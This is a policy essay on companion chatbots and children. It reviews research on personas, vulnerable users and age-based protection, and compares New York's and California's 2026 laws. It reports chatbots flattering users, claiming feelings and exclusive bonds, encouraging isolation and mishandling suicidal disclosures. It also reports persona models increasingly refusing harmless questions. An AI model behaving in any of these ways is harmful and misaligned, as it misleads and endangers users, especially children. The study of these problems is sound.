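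Comparisons within one age group are fairer, because the questions and the role stay the same. The judge scored all six models lower on handling intimacy with the moderately vulnerable adolescent than with the most or least vulnerable one. Shen and colleagues think that open distress triggers a model's safeguards, while a user who gradually tests how exclusive or secret the relationship can become does not. Wang and colleagues' conversations about loyalty and secrets are consistent with this explanation.

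### When the persona fades

Every chatbot in the simulation had a persona, so the study cannot show whether a plain assistant would have held up better. *Persistent Personas?* tested seven models both with and without personas in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The personas were eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the murderous computer HAL 9000. In some conversations the user interviewed the character about its life, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as recipes and travel plans.

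The researchers then cut each conversation off at ten points, from before the first message to the end, and added a test question at each. Some questions were dangerous, and others only sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python script. The models with a persona were less safe at first, but the gap shrank as the conversations went on. One model playing the vampire answered in character when asked at the start how to kill someone painfully, but refused after 102 rounds.

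The persona itself faded over the conversations. By the end, the researchers found 41% fewer patterns of wording that distinguished the characters from the plain models. They suggest that the character description has less influence as more conversation follows it, so the model drifts back to the manner it learned in training.

This seems to contradict OpenAI's warning about long conversations, but both can be true. If the opening instructions influence a model less as a conversation grows, the conversation's content probably influences it more. A hundred questions about recipes and hobbies are unlikely to change how the model behaves. Weeks of messages expressing loneliness and affection might, as happened when the isolated user's confidences led Qwen 3 32B to present itself as his only companion.

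Relying on a companion's persona to fade would be unwise. Personas faded less in the interviews, which are closer to how people talk to a companion, and a company can repeat the persona instructions as often as it likes. In the interviews, models with a persona also refused harmless questions more and more often, which is a nuisance for an adult but could discourage a child from asking for help.

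### Real users over two weeks

*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie et al., 2026) followed 102 adults in Australia who already used role-play companions. The researchers built a site with characters modelled on Character.AI's 500 most popular and ran it on GPT-4.1. Participants used the site for about ten minutes a day for a week, then went a week without it. They reported their mood three times a day during the first week and completed a depression questionnaire at the start, after one week and after two.

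The researchers sorted participants by their initial depression, loneliness and social anxiety. Fifty-seven scored low on all three, 12 were mainly anxious, 10 had what they call mild distress, and 23 scored high on all three. Mood tended to improve during each day's chats. Over the first week, depression scores fell in the mildly distressed and high-scoring groups. In the mildly distressed group, they rose again after the chats stopped, which Deng and colleagues describe as a rebound that the earlier relief had masked.

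The evidence for a rebound is very weak. It comes from ten people, and although the paper reports the rise as statistically significant (p = 0.04), the test statistic printed beside it (Z = 1.05) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29. Chance alone would produce a change that large more than a quarter of the time. The earlier improvement is uncertain too, because the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and people who feel low when a study begins often feel better a week later anyway.

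Risky content also did not increase during the week. An automatic filter flagged 24% of exchanges in the group with few problems and between 6% and 11% in the other groups. Most of the flagged exchanges involved violence or harassment, and at least some were clearly fiction, such as one in which a participant described a fight to an anime villain. Violence fell from 11.6% of exchanges on the first day to 8.8% on the last, and harassment fell from 8.0% to 3.8%.

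Deng and colleagues put more weight on timing. In the vulnerable groups, flagged exchanges came at less predictable points in the day's conversation, and the researchers conclude that fixed safeguards may suit these users poorly. But averages from 10 or 12 people vary more than averages from 57, so some of this irregularity would have appeared even if the groups had behaved alike.

A character's role may also matter. Mood improved with mentors and supportive friends in all four groups. It fell only when people with high scores on every measure talked to romantic companions, and that fall was small and not statistically significant. Participants chose their own characters, and in separate interviews some users said they picked one to match how they were feeling. A low mood could therefore have led some participants to choose a romantic companion.

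Real users in Guingrich and Graziano's three-week trial did not show the general decline that the simulation might suggest. But the simulation scored a chatbot's replies, while the trial measured people, and a chatbot can write worse replies without making its average user worse off. Kirk and colleagues found that a single conversation with a relationship-seeking chatbot had no effect a month later. They are more concerned that repeated conversations may leave people wanting more AI companionship.

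All these participants were adults, and Deng and colleagues excluded anyone who had a serious mental health condition or was in psychiatric treatment. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, found especially little research that followed the same adolescents over time. It describes one study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This adds to the evidence that emotional difficulties often come before reliance on chatbots.

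Zuromski and colleagues propose following adolescents at high risk, such as patients from a psychiatric ward, and measuring their chatbot use and suicidal thoughts often enough to see how both change. They would also record whether the adolescents get treatment. A chatbot might lead a teenager to put off seeking professional help, but a small proportion of users say a companion chatbot stopped them from attempting suicide.

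## Arguments for and against protecting children more than adults

No study has yet shown that companion chatbots harm children more than adults. People who want stronger protection for children therefore have to argue from what researchers know about personas and childhood, and from a view about who may choose a risk for whom. Their argument has four premises:

1. Personas invite trust and attachment.
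2. Children are less able than adults to discount a persona's friendliness.
3. Children cannot give the kind of consent that justifies leaving adults to choose for themselves.
4. The protection is worth what it takes away from children.

The first premise applies to everyone, so any reason to treat children differently must come from the second or the third, and either could be enough alone. Even if a romantic character were exactly as risky for a girl of 14 as for a woman of 40, the woman may be entitled to take that risk when the girl is not. Most of the public argument is about whether children are more vulnerable, but special protection could be justified even if they were not.

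### Whether the persona is the danger

The experiments with warmer and cooler chatbots support the first premise well. But feeling close to a chatbot is not a harm, and in the lawsuits over suicides the most serious allegations are that a chatbot mishandled a crisis. Perhaps companies should fix how chatbots handle crises and leave their friendly manner alone. The think tank ITIF (the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation) takes roughly this view. Its August 2026 paper *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* supported rules that make chatbots refer suicidal users to crisis services, and opposed rules against sycophancy.

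However, a crisis rule applies only in a crisis, so the girl who talks to Robin every evening and stops trying to make friends might never trigger it. Dependence and crises also tend to occur together. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, describes a study of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had severely harmed them. The researchers found that the chatbots were pervasively sycophantic, claimed sentience and intimacy, and gave dangerous answers in emergencies. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm only 56.4% of the time.

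Evidence from nineteen people who already blamed a chatbot cannot show which of these features caused the harm. But the objection does give a reason why crisis handling should come first and cover everyone, as JCOTS recommends: a bad answer in a crisis can lead to a user's death at any age. Limits on personas would then have to be justified by harms that develop more slowly.

### Vulnerable adults and sensible teenagers

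The American Psychological Association (APA) bases its case for special safeguards on the developing brain. In a 2025 advisory, which Gallagher (2025) quotes in *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being*, the APA warned that adolescents "may struggle to distinguish" simulated empathy from human understanding. It also said they are likely to have heightened trust in characters that present themselves as friends.

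But neither the advisory nor ITIF puts the developmental change at 18. The advisory defined adolescence as ages 10 to 25, according to UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel in report calling for guardrails* (2025), so the developmental argument covers a 24-year-old. ITIF says that children generally do not fully develop deductive reasoning and a grasp of long-term consequences until about 15 or 16, so the argument would leave out most 17-year-olds.

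Some adults are vulnerable too. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen, cites a business-school case study of Replika. The company's own research had found that its heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as bipolar disorder, terminal illness, divorce or job loss. A 16-year-old with a close family and good friends may be in less danger from Robin than a man whose wife has just left him. In Liao and colleagues' tests, a simulated 68-year-old widow received the worst answers.

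One could reply that age is a workable proxy for vulnerability, since no law can sensibly require a company to ask adults how lonely they are. This argument holds only if children are more vulnerable than adults on average, which is disputed.

A better reply is that a child has more to lose than an adult. If adolescents learn from friction with their peers, as Neugnot-Cerioli argues, a chatbot that always approves could deprive them of some of that learning. A 50-year-old who spends a year talking to such a chatbot may miss a year of better company, but he already knows how friends behave, while a 13-year-old may still be finding out. If so, the same use carries a greater risk for the child. This worry is reasonable but unproven, because nobody has measured whether a lasting gap in social skills follows.

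The man and the widow still need protection, and the second premise gives no reason to deny it to them. Their vulnerability is a reason to improve safeguards for adults, but it doesn't show that children need less protection.

### Consent

Adults are allowed to gamble, smoke and marry the wrong person. People usually defend this freedom by arguing that adults tend to know their own interests better than an official does, and that they have a right to run their own lives, even badly. Both arguments are much weaker for an 8-year-old, so her parents make many decisions for her.

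Even campaigners for equal safeguards rely on this difference. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American research and advocacy group, helped write a model law meant to protect chatbot users of every age. It would let companies train their models on an adult's messages if the adult agreed, but would ban training on a minor's messages. One of the Virginia bills that JCOTS studied would have allowed training on a minor's messages with a parent's written consent.

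Adults' consent is often poorly informed too. A lonely man may not know that a company has built a character to sound hurt when he leaves. ITIF cites a study in which users preferred sycophantic models even when the models gave bad advice. It treats this preference as a reason to keep affirming language, if the systems are safe. But people who don't realise that the advice is bad have hardly agreed to receive it. When a product misleads its users, they haven't validly consented, whatever their age, so the remedy should cover everyone.

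The third premise therefore justifies protecting children more than adults only from risks that a well-informed adult could sensibly accept, such as romantic role-play with a character she knows to be fictional. It does not justify a difference when a chatbot falsely says it is a licensed therapist, because no user benefits from being free to believe that.

If a child cannot consent, a parent normally does so instead. Children's inability to consent therefore supports requiring parental permission more directly than it supports a ban, which overrules the parents as well. *Model Legislation*, from the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a conservative American think tank, objects that the present arrangement overburdens parents, because each family has to find and block every route to a companion by itself. It proposes to treat companions as EPPC's earlier model law treated pornography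 websites. Many parents are also poorly placed to give permission. In a survey Claypool cites, 66% of parents said they had "no idea" how their children were interacting with AI.

Some products, such as cigarettes, can't be sold to children even if their parents approve. ITIF rejects the comparison between cigarettes and chatbots because every brand of cigarette contains the same dangerous chemicals, while chatbots differ from one another. This is a good argument against banning chatbots in general, but it is less convincing for a narrow class of products, such as sexual companions, that all share the feature people object to.

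### One line at 18

Consent is also a matter of degree. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child refers to a child's "evolving capacities", and Neugnot-Cerioli takes this to require protections that relax as the child grows. A single cutoff at 18 treats a 17-year-old, who may be living away from home in a few months, the same as a 6-year-old. According to JCOTS, research on child development offers little definitive support for the age thresholds in online law. JCOTS also notes that 13- and 14-year-olds were more likely than older teenagers to trust what chatbots told them, so trust differs by age even among teenagers, whom most surveys treat as one group.

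The children's-rights organisation 5Rights calls blanket bans "misguided" in *Access limitations must be part of age-appropriate design*, which is mainly about proposals to ban social media for younger teenagers. 5Rights would keep children under 13 off personalised services by default, including many AI chatbots, and then give teenagers access to risky features in stages.

Safeguards that change in stages with age fit what is known about development better than a single cutoff does. They still wouldn't suit an unusually mature 12-year-old or an unusually trusting 17-year-old, and a company would need to know each user's age more exactly, which would reduce privacy more. These are practical reasons to have few cutoffs, but there is very little case for having only one.

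### What children would lose

Restricting chatbots may deprive frightened children of real support. ITIF points out that many young people use chatbots to talk privately about LGBTQ+ identities, health or relationships because they would feel unsafe or uncomfortable doing so in person. In a British survey that Claypool cites, 12% of the children who used AI companions, and 23% of the vulnerable children among them, said they did so because they had nobody else to speak to. The Jed Foundation, an American mental health charity, calls such motives understandable in *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support*, since a chatbot can feel easier than approaching an adult or waiting for an appointment. But it also fears that AI will become a risky substitute for proper care.

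The evidence that companions provide good support is thin, and most of the trials that found a benefit tested structured programmes or adults. Most limits on personas would also still let children get a good deal of help. A boy who thinks he may be gay could still ask an assistant without a persona how other people told their parents, or where to find a helpline. But a child with nobody to talk to may want company more than information. If a government removed her companion without providing more people to talk to, she would lose a poor remedy for loneliness and still be lonely.

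Another difficulty is that many safeguards put parents in charge, and some children are unsafe at home. ITIF objects to the CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill that would collect logs of children's conversations, partly because some parents do not have their child's interests at heart. But ITIF mainly recommends parental controls, including content filters, which a hostile parent could use to block the same conversations. Safeguards that work the same way for every child avoid this problem, but sensible parents cannot adjust them.

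Children have rights to information and expression as well as protection. Digital Rights Foundation's *Oversight Board Comment Submission* (2026) says chatbots support education, creativity and access to information, but also put children's rights at risk, including freedom of expression. In the United States, JCOTS notes, the First Amendment protects a right to listen as well as to speak. In August 2026 it was too early to say whether anyone would use the amendment to challenge the new state chatbot laws. ITIF expects bans to restrict the speech that reaches children, as well as adults who cannot or will not prove their age.

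These rights count heavily against shutting children out of chatbots altogether, but only lightly against stopping a chatbot from claiming to love them. A girl who can no longer get Robin to say "I would never leave you" has lost no information. If she can no longer write a story with a jealous vampire in it, she has lost a means of expression, and many teenagers used Character.AI to write such stories. Children also have a right to freedom of thought, which Neugnot-Cerioli takes to include room to revise their views through disagreement, and a chatbot that always agrees could narrow that room.

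### Earlier alarms about new media

ITIF compares the fear of chatbots to earlier fears about television, video games and social media, and warns legislators against moral panic. It also objects to the word "addiction", which it says has no scientific or medical basis in this context.

Past research gives this objection some support. JCOTS describes a 2019 review that drew on more than 80 earlier reviews and studies of digital technology and adolescent well-being. It found only a small negative correlation between the two, in a field dominated by weak research. This offered little support for the view that social media severely harms the average teenager.

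JCOTS nevertheless draws the opposite lesson. The same researcher later worked on a report for the British government, which concluded that extreme harm to some children justified a policy response even without proof of an effect across the population. JCOTS adds that companies' voluntary promises mostly failed, and that they held much of the data that could have settled the question sooner. UNICEF Canada (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI, describing a generation "growing up inside a global experiment" while evidence on emotional dependency is "just emerging".

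Supporters of a ban say chatbots differ in kind from earlier media. According to an open letter to legislators, reprinted in Psychiatric Times' *Protecting Children From Chatbot Companions* (2025), social media "hacked attention" while companions reach the deeper need for human connection. Chatbots can also reply to a child by name, which television could not do. But people who raised alarms about earlier media also thought each new medium was unlike the old ones, so the claim needs evidence each time.

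Past false alarms are a good reason to doubt that companions are ruining the average teenager, but a much weaker reason to doubt rare and severe harm, which an average can hide. They are also a reason to prefer safeguards that are easy to reverse. JCOTS suggests reviewing what has been learned from a new law after one year, which would let legislators drop a rule that turned out to be based on panic.

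### Three positions

Some advocates want the same basic safeguards for users of all ages. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, written with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, describes children as "particularly susceptible" but "intentionally protects all users". It would restrict the use of personal data, require a clear notice that the chatbot is not human and ban chatbots from claiming to give qualified medical or legal advice. More than 70 organisations have endorsed it, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, and two Democrats introduced a version in the House of Representatives in July 2026. Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* reports that this version would also let individual users sue.

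Surprisingly, a children's group supports this position. It may appeal partly because a company can follow most of the rules without knowing which users are children. However, the rules do not treat children and adults quite equally, because they ban training on minors' messages.

A second group wants extra protection for minors without excluding them from companions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes in *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors* that chatbots not express emotions or promise loyalty to users under 18 unless a verified guardian changes the setting. 5Rights, with its stages, and the APA also belong to this group. UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* (2026) describes a growing recognition of "distinct and heightened risks for children". JCOTS combines the first two positions. It recommends that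 romance and a human-like manner be off by default for everyone, that adults be able to turn them on, and that they stay off for minors unless a parent loosens the settings.

ITIF is harder to classify because it opposes bans, content restrictions, compulsory age checks for all users and government time limits, but in effect supports extra protection for minors, most of it chosen by parents. It accepts that children's critical thinking is still developing, and it wants parental controls and a setting on the child's device that signals to apps and websites that the user is under age.

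The third position is that minors should have no companion chatbots. EPPC would "age restrict AI companions entirely out of childhood", and Claypool calls the products unsafe and defective, "especially for children and adolescents". The GUARD Act, a Senate bill that would ban AI companions for minors, passed its committee unanimously in April 2026.

The open letter also takes this position. About 1,200 people had signed it by December 2025, including dozens of leading figures in psychiatry and related fields. The first demand in the version printed by Psychiatric Times is to "ban" companion products for anyone under 18. The signing form, *Open Letter to Protect Kids from AI Companions*, uses "restrict" instead, so some signatories may have meant to support a milder measure.

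The British government has chosen a narrower ban. According to the law firm CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), it announced in June 2026 that it would bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexual or romantic role-play and make other chatbots restrict "intimate functionalities". A platonic friend like Robin might remain available to them under this rule.

### An anxious 15-year-old

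Suppose a 15-year-old boy is too anxious to tell a friend that a joke hurt him. He asks a friendly chatbot character to play the friend and practices what he might say. After four attempts he has a sentence he feels able to say, and he says it to his friend the next day.

Some teenagers seem to use skills they practised with AI in their relationships with people. JCOTS reports that nearly 40% of the teenagers who used companions said they had done so in Common Sense Media's 2025 survey. They were judging their own progress, so the true share could be lower.

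The practice could also go wrong. JCOTS describes a six-month study in which conversations that began as tasks often became more intimate. In a separate experiment with 3,000 people, those who received uncritical affirmation from AI later found it more of an effort to talk with humans. UNICEF's *Beyond algorithms* describes a hypothetical shy child who ends up talking only to chatbots. The boy might find that the character always forgives him at once and decide that the real friend is not worth the trouble.

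In a school experiment that Neugnot-Cerioli describes, pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did better while they had it but worse once it was taken away. A version designed to give hints largely avoided this loss. By analogy, a character that sometimes takes offence and then asks the boy what he might say next should prepare him better than one that admires every attempt. This is only a guess, because learning to make friends is different from learning mathematics.

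Under EPIC's rules, the boy and a 45-year-old woman rehearsing a request for a pay rise could both keep the character. The company would have to make clear to both of them that the character was not human. It could not use their personal data to profile their emotional weaknesses, which would make it harder to build a character that played on the boy's anxiety. But if he grew fond of the character and stopped calling his friend, these rules might do little about it.

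A ban on companions would prevent that if he obeyed it. He could still ask a general assistant to comment on his sentence. The law's definition of a companion would determine whether the assistant could play the friend for ten minutes, and a cautious company might refuse even if the law allowed it. If he got round the ban by claiming to be 18, he would be practising with a character set up for adults.

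Neugnot-Cerioli's version of the middle position suits the teenager best. She favours coaching with a limited purpose, in which a chatbot helps teenagers rehearse a real conversation and then directs them back to friends and trusted adults. The character could play the hurt or irritated friend without becoming a friend itself, and end by asking when he planned to have the real conversation.

Read strictly, ARI's default would not allow even that, because it rules out language that simulates a human personality. The boy would need a guardian to change the setting. If he is afraid to talk to his father, he might have to ask him for permission to practise.

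## Limits on what a persona may say to a child

The law on what a chatbot may say determines whether the anxious boy may rehearse with one that plays his friend. Until 2026, American chatbot laws mostly required notices and referrals to crisis services. California and New York have since banned chatbots from saying particular things to anyone under 18. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection and AI, considers the two laws the most comprehensive so far.

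### What the two laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that lets children use its companion chatbot must take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed S9051B on 28 October. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a company must not provide any of 12 kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" to a user it knows is a minor, or to anyone whose age it has not checked.

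Suppose a company tests its chatbot carefully, but the chatbot still tells a child that it loves her. In California, a prosecutor would have to show that the company's precautions were unreasonable. In New York, the reply alone might be a violation, because the law covers features that produce a prohibited reply "at any point" in a conversation. The company could argue that an isolated, unusual reply is not a "design feature", the law's term. The Future of Privacy Forum considers this uncertain, according to Brinsa (2026) in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*.

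The laws also cover different products. California defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The product doesn't have to be marketed as a friend, so Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to cover some general assistants. The definition excludes customer service bots, certain video game bots and stand-alone voice assistants.

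New York's law defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that keeps adapting its responses to what they say. A product needs no companionable features to qualify, so the definition fits ChatGPT as well as Replika. The law exempts a company's internal tools. It also exempts chatbots that serve only for customer service, or only for research, technical help or efficiency, if they cannot respond on other topics.

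In *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), Common Sense Media, which worked on the bill with its sponsor, justifies this breadth by saying that children who start with schoolwork and move on to personal matters are more likely to take a chatbot's replies as advice from a trusted friend. Adam Raine's parents say he, too, first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. A law limited to products sold as companions would not have covered his conversations.

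New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its text and Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave 1 June instead, and warns that the governor's approval memo may change the date. New York governors sometimes use such memos to record an agreement to amend a law in the next session, but the date in the text stands until the legislature changes it. California's law also takes effect on 1 January, but its limits on what chatbots say to children begin on 1 July 2027.

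New York's attorney general enforces the state's law and can seek up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm trained on that data. An earlier version would have let private individuals sue for punitive damages, according to *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a Business Council of New York State memo opposing the bill. The signed version has no such provision.

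California lets public prosecutors seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or parents acting for them, can also sue, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. Companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot. Those with at least $500 million in annual revenue must also have independent auditors check their compliance, with the first audit due by January 2029 in most cases.

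### The two lists side by side

The table leaves out limits on memory, which New York puts in its list and California handles through default settings.

| Subject | New York forbids | California requires reasonable measures against |
|---|---|---|
| Being a person | Suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions | Claiming to be sentient, conscious, capable of emotion or human |
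| Relationship | Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship, or an authority role | Claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship |
| Romance | No separate clause | Expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child |
| Opinions | Framing a reply as the chatbot's personal opinion or emotional appeal | No clause |
| Praise | Flattery or sycophancy | Excessive praise or flattery, out of proportion to the context |
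| Emotional support | Unsolicited questions or remarks about the user's emotions | Encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support |
| Secrecy and outside help | Encouraging secrecy, isolation or not seeking help | Discouraging the child from telling an appropriate adult about health or safety concerns; encouraging hidden use |
| Keeping the child there | Putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails | Discouraging breaks, urging frequent returns, or asking for spending to keep the relationship going |
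| Medical role | Covered only through "professional relationship" | Attempting to diagnose or treat, unless regulated as a medical device |
| Self-harm, drugs and disordered eating | Endorsing, promoting or facilitating them | Encouraging them |
| Sexual content | Sexually explicit conduct and child sexual abuse material | Obscene matter and sexual abuse material |

New York's attorney general can expand the state's list to include other features that simulate companionship. California's list has no such provision, but it still allows chatbots to give children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying.

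New York's clauses on personas are mostly broader than California's. If a boy asks a chatbot which of two films is better, California's law allows it to answer "I prefer the first one," while New York forbids any reply framed as the chatbot's own opinion, even if the user asks for one.

That rule could interfere with safety. Most of the chatbots that Clark tested approved of a teenager's plan to spend a month alone in a bedroom. A good chatbot would have objected, but in New York it could not say "I don't think you should do that," because that is an opinion. It would have to object impersonally, perhaps with "A month without seeing anyone is likely to make this harder." That is still a clear objection, but a teenager may find it easier to ignore.

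California targets emotional reliance more directly, while New York forbids several things that might lead to it. The research doesn't show which approach would work better, because Kim and colleagues did not test claimed feelings, praise and promises separately. Limits on sycophancy have stronger support, because Chi and colleagues found that the same model agreed more with users when it played their friend. There is no comparable evidence that a chatbot harms children by claiming to have a favourite film.

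### What adults still get

In New York, an adult who passes an age check may use a chatbot with all 12 features. The argument about consent justifies this for a fictional boyfriend. But the list also includes promoting suicide and encouraging users not to seek professional help, and no adult benefits from a chatbot that does either. New York would have done better to forbid some features for everyone and others only for minors.

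Adults in New York do have some protection from an earlier law, which S9051B leaves in force. Since November 2025, companies whose chatbots simulate a human relationship have had to disclose that users are talking to AI. They must also have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, as Mitrani explains in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Penalties can reach $15,000 a day.

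In California, two similar duties still apply for users of every age. A company must disclose that its companion chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would be misled, and it must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Beyond that, SB 1119 leaves companies free to offer adults a chatbot that claims to love them and constantly flatters them.

Some adults will get the children's version. In California, a company doesn't have to determine ages if it gives every user the children's protections. In New York, a company has to withhold the 12 features until it has checked a user's age. In practice, both laws separate users a company has identified as adults from everyone else.

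### Testing two comforting conversations

Kim and colleagues' two sample conversations are a useful test because both chatbots try to help a student whose group ignored their ideas. The relational chatbot ends with "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime."

In New York, "I care" suggests a human emotion, and "always here to listen to you" implies a personal relationship. The sentence would probably break two clauses, and it might also break a third if an official considered it an emotional appeal. In California, "I care" comes close to claiming that the chatbot is capable of emotion. The offer to listen at any time could count as encouraging reliance for emotional support, although the company might point out that the chatbot also sends the student back to the group. California's clause about a special bond wouldn't apply, because the chatbot doesn't claim to understand the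 student better than others do.

The relational chatbot also says it is proud of the student. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum uses a similar line, "I'm proud of you for telling me that," to ask where encouragement becomes flattery. In New York, a chatbot's claim to feel pride may be a problem even if the praise is not excessive, because pride is a human emotion.

The transparent chatbot, which was meant to be the honest alternative, tells the student, "That seems like a thoughtful decision." An official could read this as the chatbot's opinion, because a decision that "seems" thoughtful must seem so to somebody. A company would reply that the sentence assesses the decision without presenting a personal view. That is the more natural reading, but New York's law doesn't define what counts as a personal opinion.

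The sentence is also praise. In ordinary English, flattery means insincere or excessive praise, and by that standard a mild compliment for a sensible plan is safe. However, *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an earlier draft of New York's law covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety. The legislature removed that condition, so a company can't easily argue that harmless flattery falls outside the law. California's version is much clearer, and the sentence is lawful under it because the praise is not out of proportion to the decision.

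A cautious New York company could replace the line with "Telling the group gives them a chance to respond," and little would be lost. But if a chatbot never said anything encouraging over a whole conversation, children might go back to a friendlier one that doesn't comply with the law, since most of the children in the experiment preferred the relational style.

### Tutors and characters

Suppose a girl is learning algebra with a chatbot. "Correct. Multiplying both sides by 3 keeps the equation balanced" should be lawful in both New York and California. "As your tutor, I want you to try question 4 again" is harder to defend in New York, where the chatbot may not imply a professional relationship or an authority role. "You're brilliant at this!" might count as flattery in New York, while in California its lawfulness would depend on how well she had done.

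A tutor that could discuss only algebra might fall outside California's definition, because it couldn't meet a user's social needs. In New York, it would need to fit the exemption for "research or technical assistance", and it is unclear whether teaching counts as either. A tutor that can also chat about football loses the exemption even if teaching counts.

Fiction raises a bigger problem, because New York forbids replies suggesting that the chatbot is "a real or fictional individual or character" who is human, alive or has human emotions. A chatbot playing Marie Curie that says "I was born in Warsaw" seems to break this rule even if a label on the screen identifies it as AI, as does Noel, the 12-year-old character in the Canadian design lessons. The talking tree in Jayathilake and Ma's review would also have trouble complying, because a tree is alive, but a robot character that denied having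 feelings might be allowed.

A chatbot can still write about such characters. A girl could write a story about a jealous vampire with the chatbot's help, because the story doesn't suggest that the chatbot is the vampire. She could not interview the chatbot as the vampire. This limit is workable for many school tasks. A chatbot can explain what Curie discovered without pretending to be her, although pupils may find the explanation less interesting than an interview.

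California's law leaves more room for personas. Its clause covers claims that the chatbot itself is human or capable of emotion, and a company could argue that the claims of a clearly labelled Curie persona are only about Curie. But the law also covers "simulating" romantic interest in the child as well as expressing it, so a fictional setting would not exempt a character like the Daenerys in the Garcia lawsuit. That rule would not cover a story about two lovers, as long as neither was in love with the child.

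A 15-year-old who wants to rehearse telling a friend that a joke hurt him could probably do so in California with a character that made its role clear. He couldn't in New York, because the character would have to claim hurt feelings and a friendship, which the law forbids. Neither state lets parents lift the limits on what a persona says, although California lets them change certain other settings. Denying parents that choice is hard to defend for a harmless exercise, because a child's inability to consent is normally a reason to ask the parents. It is easier to defend for sexual content or encouragement to self-harm.

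### How developers apply such limits

A developer can't write every reply in advance, so it has to get the model to follow a list of prohibitions. Developers usually write these as rules, then put them in the system prompt or train the model on replies that obey them.

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the published document that describes how its models should behave. They rule out immersive romantic role-play with teenagers, as well as sexual or violent role-play in the first person, even when the user calls the request fiction. They also favour directing teenagers to people they can trust offline. They do not prohibit friendliness, praise or opinions in general, so a chatbot could follow them and still break New York's law.

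In August 2025, Reuters reported on a leaked internal Meta document, more than 200 pages long, that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples mistaken and removed them. The following month, Business Insider reported that revised guidelines prohibited romantic role-play with minors. Most parents would expect any company to forbid such conversations, but before the leak they could not have known that Meta's rules allowed them. California's law should make a similar case less likely, because a company that admits children will have to publish a general description of the measures it takes on each of the 14 behaviours.

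Written rules are only partly effective. The safety instruction that Mock and colleagues tested greatly reduced failures involving emotional dependence but did not eliminate them. A company in California could cite such an improvement as evidence that its measures were reasonable, but in New York many of the remaining failures might still be violations.

Developers can also have a second model check a draft reply against the rules and either block or rewrite it before the child sees it. Blocking is simpler, but a child who needed help may then get a stock refusal, like those in Arif and colleagues' tests.

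A rewriter tries to keep the useful part of the draft so that the child can still talk about what happened. Robin told the girl who sat alone at lunch that it had been thinking about her all day, and promised never to leave her. A rewriter could remove the claim and the promise, leaving "That sounds like a horrible lunch. What happened?", and then ask whom she might sit with tomorrow.

The second model can also make mistakes, such as missing an unusually worded declaration of love or deleting a harmless joke. Unless the developer gives it the earlier conversation, it checks each reply separately and could therefore approve 30 evenings of lawful chat in which nobody mentioned the girl's classmates.

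### Where parents and experts draw the line

Yaman Yu and colleagues found a similar division between single remarks and long patterns in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025). They held 26 interviews with parents and experts in developmental psychology, who looked at excerpts from young people's real conversations with companions. Parents treated single events, such as flirtation or a mention of suicide, as high risk, while the experts looked for patterns over time, such as repeated references to self-harm or continuing dependence.

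New York's law is closer to the parents' approach, because one sentence may be enough to violate it. Such a rule is easier to enforce, since an official can check a sentence in a chat log much more easily than he can show that a child became dependent over six months. But the evidence on long relationships better supports the experts. The risk assessments that California requires could examine patterns that develop over time if companies tested conversations lasting weeks, but the law doesn't specify how long the tests must be.

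Both groups in the interviews also considered how mature the young person was and how old the character appeared to be. Neither law's list makes these distinctions, so a chatbot must observe the same limits with a 17-year-old as with a 6-year-old, even though a claim to have feelings is more likely to mislead the younger child.

### Is the New York law too vague?

Gluck told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which she said raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." A company facing $25,000 per violation has good reason to stay well away from that boundary, so it may restrict more speech than the legislature intended.

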